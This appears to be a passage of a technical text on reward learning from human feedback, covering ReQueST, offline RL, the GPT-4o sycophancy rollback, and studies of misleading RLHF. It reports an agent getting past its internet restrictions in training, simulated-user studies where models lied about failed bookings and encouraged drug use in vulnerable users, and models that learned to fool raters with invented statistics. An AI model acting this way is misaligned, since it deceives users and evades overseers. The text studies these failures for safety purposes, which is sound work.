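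The simplest version of the method assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter would discard their labels. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users to reduce this problem. The two models can be successive versions of the same policy, so the reward model would also be trained on comparisons between old and new behaviour.

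## Risks of running an unfinished policy to collect feedback

To collect feedback on the current policy's behaviour, the developer has to let the policy act before it is finished, and it will act in states where its reward model is wrong. When users compare two versions of a chat model, for example, some of them are getting answers from a policy that is still in training. A crash in a racing game does no harm, but a real car has to crash, or come close, before anyone can give the clip a low rating.

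An unfinished policy can harm its surroundings or the people who give feedback. It can also make the labels unreliable if it learns to get approval for behavior that doesn't deserve it, and collecting more labels can then make the problem worse.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) have people label simulated behaviour instead of an unfinished policy's real behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, first uses recordings to fit a model of the environment that predicts what follows each action. It then uses this model to generate short trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several classifiers are trained on these labels and together form the reward model. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions, the agent begins to act, using both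 models to plan.

ReQueST composes its queries with four objectives:

- **Highest uncertainty.** The classifiers disagree most about these trajectories.
- **Highest predicted reward.** If the reward model has an exploit, it should turn up here.
- **Lowest predicted reward.** These queries supply examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.
- **Greatest novelty.** These trajectories are far from anything the person has labelled, which helps early on, when the uncertainty estimates are poor.

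Each query maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)$, where $J$ is the score for one of the objectives and $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the environment model. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the queries more realistic. In the racing example, optimising the second objective could produce a clip of the agent spinning on the spot, because the reward model scores spinning at 1.5. A person could then correct that score before the agent tried spinning.

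In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It trained from a corner near the goal but was tested from the opposite corner, near the trap. The ordinary approach, labelling what a reward-seeking policy did during training, produced no labels near the trap, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Its queries also exposed an error in the early reward model, which gave high reward to the area beyond the goal as well as the goal itself. The highest-reward queries therefore landed in that area and were labelled neutral.

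Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour imagined queries. They also hand-coded the rules of movement and used a program to supply the labels. When the agent started its tests in the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Where acting is safe, the current policy's own behaviour may therefore be better to label. Collecting data for the environment model can also be dangerous, since their car-racing recordings came from random driving. They reply that one environment model can serve many later tasks, so the data need not be collected again for each one.

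### A test with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with human feedback. Their agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to stay safe, and recorded about 15,000 trajectories for the environment model. Labelling took another 10 hours. A contractor watched each imagined clip and drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near an edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The next 200 were those the reward model rated highest or lowest, so this test used only two of the four objectives.

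A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by contractors making the recordings. Removing the recordings that contained falls did not significantly change how safely the trained agent behaved.

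The second version of the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them set the reward the agent received. The standard agent largely ignored the apples and pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they stood close to its path.

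Exploration took 94% of the human time. Agents stopped improving after roughly 250 reward curves, so most of the human time went into the environment model, and even that model was poor. Apples appeared and disappeared in its predictions, and long predictions degraded into jumbled colours. Rahtz and colleagues therefore couldn't test the finished agent's safety in simulation. They chose the reward model's settings based on how well agents performed in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not work for a real-world task. The count of falls during training excludes those trials.

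The method also needs raters who can recognise danger and people who can explore safely, which is difficult in tasks such as flying a helicopter. It works best when there are visible warning signs before a situation becomes dangerous. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor becomes unsafe the moment it opens its grip, so there is little near-dangerous behaviour to record.

Tool-using language models act on networks and other people's systems, which are hard to simulate in full. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, although the reward signal already penalised such behaviour. Because a penalty comes after the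 act, preventing the act depends on limiting what the policy can reach and stopping the run quickly if a limit fails.

### Who sees the bad output

Raters have to read disturbing responses to label them. If 1% of a policy's responses are disturbing, a rater who compares 200 pairs a day will read about four disturbing responses daily. Choosing queries carefully could raise that number a lot. A rule that selects for the lowest predicted reward finds cars leaving the road in a racing game, but in a chat model it would select threats and encouragement to self-harm.

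Rahtz and colleagues report milder harms to raters. The work was extremely monotonous, and a slow interface gave contractors mild motion sickness during one round of labelling. The researchers recommend good pay, unlimited breaks and spreading the work over many people so that nobody does it for long. These precautions are also sensible for disturbing material, but the study didn't measure whether they help. Leaving the most obvious cases to an AI judge, as in *RLTHF*, would also reduce raters' exposure.

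Raters know they are testing a model, but a user asking about a medical problem may not know that the answer comes from an experimental version. Staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first, limits how many people a bad policy can reach. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a test on 1% of them would still involve 5 million.

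### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated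 the effects of these changes.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small user trial suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' response and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on the 27th, and the next day it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

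The trial limited early exposure, but it could not catch this fault because it mainly measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like a sycophantic one. A larger trial would only have measured this more precisely. The testers' unease was the better warning. OpenAI has since said it will give testers' judgements more weight, test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

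### Training on approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest policy and gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers then trained the policy on those ratings.

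Other language models simulated four groups of users: people who wanted support for a harmful habit, people who wanted help with a booking, people wondering whether to try something risky, and people asking political questions. The researchers set up these simulated users to reward the wrong behaviour in certain situations. For example, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that and tended to give a thumbs down if the assistant admitted it.

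Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant claimed that bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of travelling. It encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Few real users would reward a policy for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first task with only a small share of users who did so. Even when that share was 2%, the policy learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them to take drugs while behaving properly with everyone else. Among 500 million users, 2% is 10 million people. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would still have a 13% chance of seeing none with these users.

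Neither of two safeguards reliably prevented the harmful behaviour. The researchers first mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data. The harmful behaviour barely declined, but the models did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so they looked safer than they were. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which the judge was less likely to catch.

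The results depend on how the simulated users behave. Williams and colleagues call the set-up for risky choices unrealistic, and they assumed the 2% in the other task rather than estimating it. The study shows only that if some users reward harmful answers and the policy can tell who they are, ordinary training can teach it to find and exploit them.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

A hired rater is harder to exploit in this way, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn to give answers that persuade raters in general. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with people on two tasks that have known correct answers.

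In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

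The researchers trained each question-answering policy against one of two reward models, one fitted to judgements on this kind of task and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how raters check code.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
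|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the rise. Less effort by the raters doesn't explain it either, because they used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

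The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. They invented statistics, chose misleading quotations and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. Their programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the original's, but the raters' tests caught only the original's error.

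The result is limited because the models had only 7 billion parameters, the raters worked to a short deadline, and the increase in errors was barely statistically significant with ten programmers. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the raters' skill or time. But the raters had relevant experience, practice on the interface and a financial incentive to be careful, so hiring competent people was not enough to prevent the increase in errors.

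### How retraining reinforces the error

Labelling the policy's own behaviour helps correct exploits only if raters can recognise them, as the labelling program could in the Atari experiments. If a rater mistakes an exploit for good behaviour, the new label trains the reward model to favour it.

Suppose an assistant can either admit that a booking failed or claim that it succeeded. If users prefer the false claim 73% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices scores it 1 point higher than the admission. Collecting ten times as many labels makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't correct the error. If the policy then learns a more convincing version of the claim, which users prefer 90% of the time, the next round of feedback widens the gap to $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2 points. If the starting policy makes the false claim 1% of the time and the penalty strength is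 $\beta=0.5$, the exponential formula from earlier gives a rate of about 7% under the first reward model and 45% under the second.

Adding raters doesn't necessarily help, because a majority vote makes the label worse when a wrong answer persuades most people. Suppose each wrong answer fools each rater independently at the rates in the table's first row. Before training, a single rater approves a wrong answer 41% of the time, and a majority of five raters does so 33% of the time. After training, those rates rise to 65% and 77%.

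The evidence for the complete loop of collecting feedback and retraining on it comes from simulation. Williams and colleagues trained on fresh ratings in every round, but their users were language models. Wen and colleagues had real people judge the finished policies, but did not retrain on the verdicts. Retraining on verdicts that are wrong 58% of the time would probably do harm, but the experiment did not test this.

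### Checks that don't rely on first impressions

The most useful safeguard against persuasion is a label based on what actually happened. For a booking, the developer can check the airline's system or ask the traveller after the trip. Wen and colleagues provide some support for this approach. When they trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of raters' judgement, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. For programs, they rewarded passing every test rather than only the two simplest.

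This only works where there is an outcome to check. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it gave no results. Long-term satisfaction covers more kinds of conversation, but it is a weaker standard because someone can remain satisfied with bad advice. Waiting for outcomes also makes the labels out of date. If a developer updates the policy every week and outcomes take six weeks to arrive, the labels describe a policy six versions old.

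Giving raters more time should help with answers they can verify. Groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers to the reading questions, so the task was within human ability. But raters need to spend the extra time on the current policy's answers, because careful labels on old behaviour aren't enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the task-specific reward model learned from people who had no deadline, and the policy trained against it still became more misleading.

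Automated detection has been less promising so far. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes of this type had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

Simulating users protects people from a bad policy during training, but it doesn't make the feedback trustworthy, because a simulated user can be as easy to please as a real one. Training on recorded conversations also avoids exposing anyone to the unfinished policy, but it provides no labels on the policy's new behaviour. For developers who do collect such labels, the studies support keeping a separate group of raters who have time to check facts and whose verdicts are never used for training. If users' approval rises but these raters find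 no improvement, the developer has a reason to stop before the next round.

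## What can be done when only fixed data is available

The methods described so far for correcting a reward model assume that someone can label what the current policy does, but sometimes nobody can. A hospital can't go back and give last year's patients a different dose, and it shouldn't try an unfinished policy on current patients. A carmaker's driving logs show only the manoeuvres its drivers made. A developer who downloads a public set of comparisons may have no raters and may not know which model wrote the responses.

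These situations rule out different things, though. A doctor can still read two old records and say which patient got better care. A chat model can keep writing responses even if nobody reads them, and a robot with a simulator can keep practising. The developer can correct more or less of the reward model's error depending on whether they can still collect new feedback or generate new behaviour.

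### New labels on an old log

If people can still answer questions, they can label old recordings. (They can also label imagined behaviour, as in ReQueST, if the log is good enough to fit a model of the environment.) The method that Shin and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Cut the recorded runs into snippets, ask a person to compare a few random pairs, and fit several reward models to the answers.
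2. Score other pairs by how much the reward models disagree. If a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first snippet, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest for an even split.
3. Ask the person about the highest-scoring pair, retrain the reward models, and repeat.
4. Use the result to put a reward on every step in the log.
5. Train a policy on the log alone, with any offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

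For the last step, they mostly use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to more reward than usual.

The method needs few questions when the task is simple. In a small maze, a program that knew the goal answered five questions at the start and one in each later round. After 15 answers, the policy did nearly as well as one trained with the true reward on all 1 million recorded steps. Fifteen answers weren't enough in a larger maze, but 25 taught an agent to detour around a forbidden area.

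The trained policy can also do things that the log shows only in fragments. One log held 1,000 runs in which a cart with a pole hinged on top moved at random. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200. A policy trained to balance the pole did so for 111 steps, and another trained to spin it anticlockwise did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the log. The offline algorithm combines good moments from different runs, so the log doesn't need to contain a complete good run.

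Six people also tried the method in the larger maze. The best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. But each person had first answered 100 questions about random pairs, and the algorithm then chose from those pairs, so the trial doesn't show that 15 questions are enough for people.

Choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice in four of the five tasks that Shin and colleagues consider suitable for testing. In their conclusion they claim it won in all five, but their results show random choice ahead in a traffic simulation. Each result averages only three runs.

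### When the reward hardly matters

Those five tasks were what remained after a check that more researchers should probably run. Before learning any rewards, Shin and colleagues took logs from D4RL, a public collection for testing offline reinforcement learning, and replaced every reward with zero or with the average over the whole log. Neither substitute says anything about which actions are good. They report these scores with AWR:

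| Log | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately good behaviour | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| HalfCheetah, moderately good behaviour | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| Larger maze, trips to random goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

By their measure, trivial substitutes lost less than a fifth of the available improvement in 12 of 17 tasks.

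AWR's training objective shows how this can happen. It maximises

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(R_{s,a}-V(s)\big)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the log, $R_{s,a}$ is the return recorded after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the usual return from that state. If all rewards are zero, the exponential is 1 everywhere and the objective is ordinary behaviour cloning. On a log of competent behaviour, copying works well.

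Training with a constant positive reward can work better than copying the data, because runs differ in length. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task, a run ends when the robot falls. At 1 point per step, a 1,000-step run earns ten times as much as a 100-step run, so advantage-weighted regression (AWR) learns to imitate the runs in which the robot stayed up longer.

This weakens a common kind of evidence for offline reward learning. A researcher withholds the true rewards from a public log, learns a reward model from human feedback or demonstrations, trains a policy offline, and finds that it performs nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards. On many of these logs, the policy would perform nearly as well even if the reward model had learned nothing.

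On the HalfCheetah log of random behaviour, learned rewards reached 114% of the true reward's performance, but this is weak evidence because the true reward produced a score of only 11 there, compared with 4,096 on the log of moderately good running. The mazes are much better evidence because the true reward makes a large difference in them.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms can learn good policies even from misleading rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true ones. On several datasets, the resulting policies did better than the behaviour recorded in the data, and in a few cases better than policies trained on the true reward.

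Offline algorithms are designed to be cautious. They assign low value to anything the log doesn't cover, so a policy trained this way tends to stay where there is data. In one example, an agent in a grid should reach a key and avoid lava. The recorded runs stopped early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. Going to the key was therefore the only way never to run out of data, and the cautious algorithm learned to do so from each of three wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning failed on the same log.

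The choice of what to record can partly determine how the policy behaves, as the reward does. This gives some protection against an exploitable reward model, because a policy that stays within the log can't find exploits outside it. The protection is weaker on varied logs, which offer many ways to stay within the data, some of them bad. In the Hopper logs that mix many policies' behaviour, policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. Earlier results favoured broad coverage because it gives raters better behaviour to label, but a developer who doubts the reward model has some reason to prefer a narrower log of competent behaviour, even though it limits how good the policy can become.

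Li and colleagues warn that the way data is recorded can also lead a policy to learn the wrong behaviour. Hospital records end when a patient dies, but also when a patient recovers and goes home, so an algorithm that favours long records could learn to keep people in hospital.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much a log helps by training on it with each of the three wrong rewards and taking the lowest true return, $J_{\text{worst}}$. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return, their score is $J^*/(J^*-J_{\text{worst}})$. When $J^*$ is 100, a worst return of 90 gives a score of 10 and a worst return of 0 gives a score of 1. When the score is high, good performance on the log is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

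### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer with no raters can still change how much each old comparison counts. Suppose raters compared responses from the starting policy $\pi_1$, and training has since produced $\pi_i$. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model after multiplying each comparison's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)},$$

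where $x$ is the prompt and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The weight is how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to produce that pair. The rater's probability of preferring $y_w$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. With enough data, the weighted average loss on old pairs equals the ordinary average loss on pairs from the current policy. Refitting needs no new labels and no new responses, although the policy does write new responses as it trains.

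Reweighting is most useful when the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a bumpy reward over a square of possible actions and a reward model with four hidden units. The model fit the region where the starting policy acted but was wrong elsewhere. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell. When they refitted the model to the reweighted data after every 200,000 samples, the region where it was accurate moved with the policy, and the policy came close to the best action after three stages.

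The language-model experiments used a gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs from the starting policy and to judge the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | Three stages with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
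| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The top row is an average over three seeds, and each of the other rows comes from a single seed. The 28-point jump is probably partly due to bad luck in the ordinary run, because that run's policy did worse than a policy less than half its size. Refitting added about 19% to the computing time in a run with the smallest Pythia model, which is a small expense compared with human labelling.

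It is much less clear that the weights produced the gains. Full weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them heavily for language models. They capped the ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair can count more than 1.0023 times as much as it would without weights, and a pair that has become a billion times less likely still counts 98% as much. Pairs of long responses can become even less likely, so the weights aren't all equal, but they correct far less than the formula does.

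The method also resets the KL penalty's reference to the current policy at the start of each stage. In a comparison with one seed, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, and resetting the reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so most of the gain came from the KL change. Some of the rest could come from refitting itself, because a new reward model may make different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit. A refit with equal weights would test this, but the reported comparisons don't include one.

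Reweighting old comparisons can't make up for missing labels, even when the weights are exact. In the racing example, about two in 1,000 old comparisons are between the exploit and ordinary driving. Each of these would get a weight of about 47.5, while a comparison of two ordinary clips would get 0.0025. The two labels would therefore carry about 97% of the total weight, and one mistaken answer would badly distort the learned reward. If the old policy used the exploit in only one clip in a million, the chance of it appearing in 1,000 pairs would be 0.2%, so there would usually be no example of it to reweight.

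Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the refitted model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, much like the earlier bound for a frozen reward model. If that weight doubles, keeping the bound the same takes roughly four times as many comparisons. The method also requires the old policy's probability for every response, which someone who downloads a dataset by unknown authors doesn't have.

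### New states and the same demonstrations

A robot with a simulator can visit new states indefinitely, even if the only human data is a set of demonstrations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses those states to keep changing the reward. In the version by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each cycle runs the current policy, trains a classifier to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and then trains the policy on a reward taken from the classifier. In its simplest form, the classifier's estimate that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert is

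$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a learned function and $\pi$ is the current policy. The reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

Suppose the racing agent spins 95% of the time in a situation where the expert spins 0.1% of the time. A perfect classifier would learn $f=\log 0.001$ for spinning, so the reward for spinning is $\ln(0.001/0.95)$, or about −6.9. The reward for ordinary driving is $\ln(0.999/0.05)$, or about 3.0. The next round of training therefore pushes the agent back towards driving. A frozen reward model can't adjust this way. No one has to notice the exploit, because the classifier learns that the expert rarely spins.

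But the same calculation also gives a reward of −6.9 if the agent discovers a faster line through a corner and takes it 95% of the time, while the expert takes it only 0.1% of the time. The demonstrations record how often the expert did each thing, but not whether the expert would approve of something new. A rater shown clips of both behaviors could tell them apart at once. The method can't, and it doesn't need to under Fu and colleagues' assumption that the expert is already optimal.

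They show that in this simple form the best $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's own policy. Training on it encourages mimicry, which can fail when the environment changes. For example, a reward for turning left at a junction is useless after someone moves the exit. They therefore split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The terms with $h$ capture how useful a state is for reaching later rewards in this environment, and $g$ represents the reward for being in the state. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also links this recovery to a state-only reward.

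An agent could in principle use $g$ to find a better route than any in the demonstrations. In Fu and colleagues' tests, policies trained on $g$ were optimal or nearly optimal in environments that differed from the original. Their expert, however, was a program trained on the true reward, whereas human drivers make mistakes. If the driver brakes too early in every demonstration, a method that treats the driving as optimal must infer that the driver wanted to brake early.

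The classifier's reward is also hard to reuse. Once the policy matches the expert, $f-\log\pi$ is zero for everything the policy does. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that a classifier trained to this point can't be used as the reward to train a new policy from scratch. Separating out $g$ is meant to avoid this. All of these methods also have to run the policy somewhere, so a hospital with only patient records can't use them without a trustworthy simulator.

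### A chat model trained only on recorded conversations

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) chose not to collect new data during training, although they had access to users. They worried that a model learning from live conversations would pick up abusive language from users, as a Microsoft chatbot had in 2016. They also wanted to test each model before users talked to it. So they put more than 40 existing dialogue models online, recorded the conversations, removed profanity and invalid inputs, and trained new models on the remaining 45,179 pairs of user messages and replies.

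Their rewards came mostly from the conversations themselves. Users could vote for or against individual replies, but they voted too rarely for the votes to be easy to train on. The researchers wrote about 30 automatic measures, such as whether the user laughed or sounded happy, and kept those that were higher for replies with positive votes. Conversation length failed this check, so time spent chatting may be a poor sign of satisfaction.

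Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible word and picks the word with the highest estimate, failed badly. With 20,000 words to choose from, some estimates are far too high by chance. An agent that could act would try those words and correct its estimates, but with a fixed log the errors remain. One model was rewarded for asking questions and learned to produce strings of barely grammatical ones.

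Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the model close to a pretrained language model. They also calculated each estimate several times with different parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest result. Most offline methods include caution penalties and limits on policy change like these. They keep a policy away from behaviour where its estimates are unreliable, but can't show which of that behaviour people would have liked.

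Eighty paid raters then talked to the finished models and gave 600 sets of ratings. The total below is the sum of five scores, each out of 7. The last column shows how positively users reacted, in standard deviations from the average.

| Model | Total rating | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting language model, no reinforcement learning | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| Offline training with KL penalty, two versions | 12.2 and 11.3 | 0.10 and 0.25 |
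| An earlier offline method | 10.2 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 8.7 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty clearly helped compared with the other offline methods, but all of these models were rated below the language model that Jaques and colleagues started from. Training made users laugh more and sound happier, as intended, but the conversations got worse. Diversity dropped the most. The trained models repeated themselves, perhaps because a small log contains only a narrow range of replies that earned high rewards. Models trained on a single measure did better, and the best of them, rewarded for avoiding repetition, scored 15.5.

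The researchers needed new human judgements to find this out. They kept those judgements out of training, so their models never learned from live users. But a developer who had nothing beyond the log would have seen only that the reward went up.

| Method | What it still collects | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling an old log (Shin and colleagues) | Comparisons of recorded behaviour | Reward errors on behaviour in the log | Errors on behaviour nobody recorded |
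| Reweighting comparisons (Ackermann and colleagues) | The policy's responses, unlabelled | A poor fit to behaviour that was rare in the old data | Wrong labels, or exploits with no old comparisons |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu and colleagues) | The policy's new states | Exploits that look unlike the demonstrations | The expert's mistakes, or low scores for better-than-expert actions |
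| Offline dialogue training (Jaques and colleagues) | Nothing during training | Some overestimates of replies missing from the log | A reward that measures the wrong thing |
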